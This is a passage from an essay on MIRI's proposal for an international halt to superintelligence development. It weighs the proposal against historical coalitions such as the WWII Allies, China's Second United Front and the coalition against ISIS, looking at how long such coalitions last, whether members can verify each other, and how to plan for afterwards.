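| World War II Allies, 1941–1945 | The Western powers and the Soviet Union | They defeated Germany, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin three years later |
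| Second United Front, 1936–1946 | Chinese Nationalists and Communists | Their troops fought each other in January 1941, and full civil war resumed in 1946 |
| Coalition against ISIS, 2014–2019 | The United States and Iran, and Turkey and Kurdish forces | ISIS lost its last territory in March 2019, and Turkey attacked the Kurdish forces that October |

These examples do show that deeply hostile governments can cooperate. The United States sent the Soviet Union about $11 billion in supplies during World War II, although neither government liked or trusted the other.

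MIRI concedes that coalitions "only last so long as their threat does", and some have ended sooner. The Ottomans rebuilt their fleet within a year of losing it at Lepanto, but Venice decided that peace and trade were worth more than continuing to fight. Russia left World War I after a revolution, while Germany was still fighting. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists fought each other while Japan occupied much of the country. An AI coalition would face the same risk if a member's government changed or decided that the danger was smaller than it had thought.

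Nearly all of these coalitions also formed after the enemy had started attacking. The Greeks organised before Xerxes invaded, but Persia had landed an army at Marathon nine years earlier. The Soviet Union had a pact with Germany until the day Germany invaded. Countries joining a halt would have to act on a forecast, before superintelligence existed. MIRI imagines a world in which either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has serious doubts about going ahead. The two countries would then agree less about the threat than the Allies did about Hitler.

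Military allies don't usually have to disarm. Each member of the World War II alliance built the largest forces it could, and none had to open its weapons laboratories to the others. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the atomic bomb secret from the Soviet Union, but Stalin knew about the bomb anyway because he had spies at Los Alamos. A halt to advanced AI would require the United States and China to stop building what they consider their most important technology and let each other verify that they had stopped, which the wartime allies never attempted.

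MIRI expects the threat from superintelligence to become clearer over time. If it does, a halt would have one advantage over a wartime alliance, because the danger would give countries a reason to cooperate until someone learned how to build superintelligence safely. But a successful halt would also remove the most convincing evidence of the danger. While the Greeks could see the Persian fleet, a new leader taking office after 20 quiet years under a halt might reasonably wonder whether there had ever been a threat.

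MIRI recommends that a coalition plan early for what comes afterwards, and cites the Bretton Woods conference of July 1944, where the Allies designed a post-war financial system. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the agreement but refused to join after the war.
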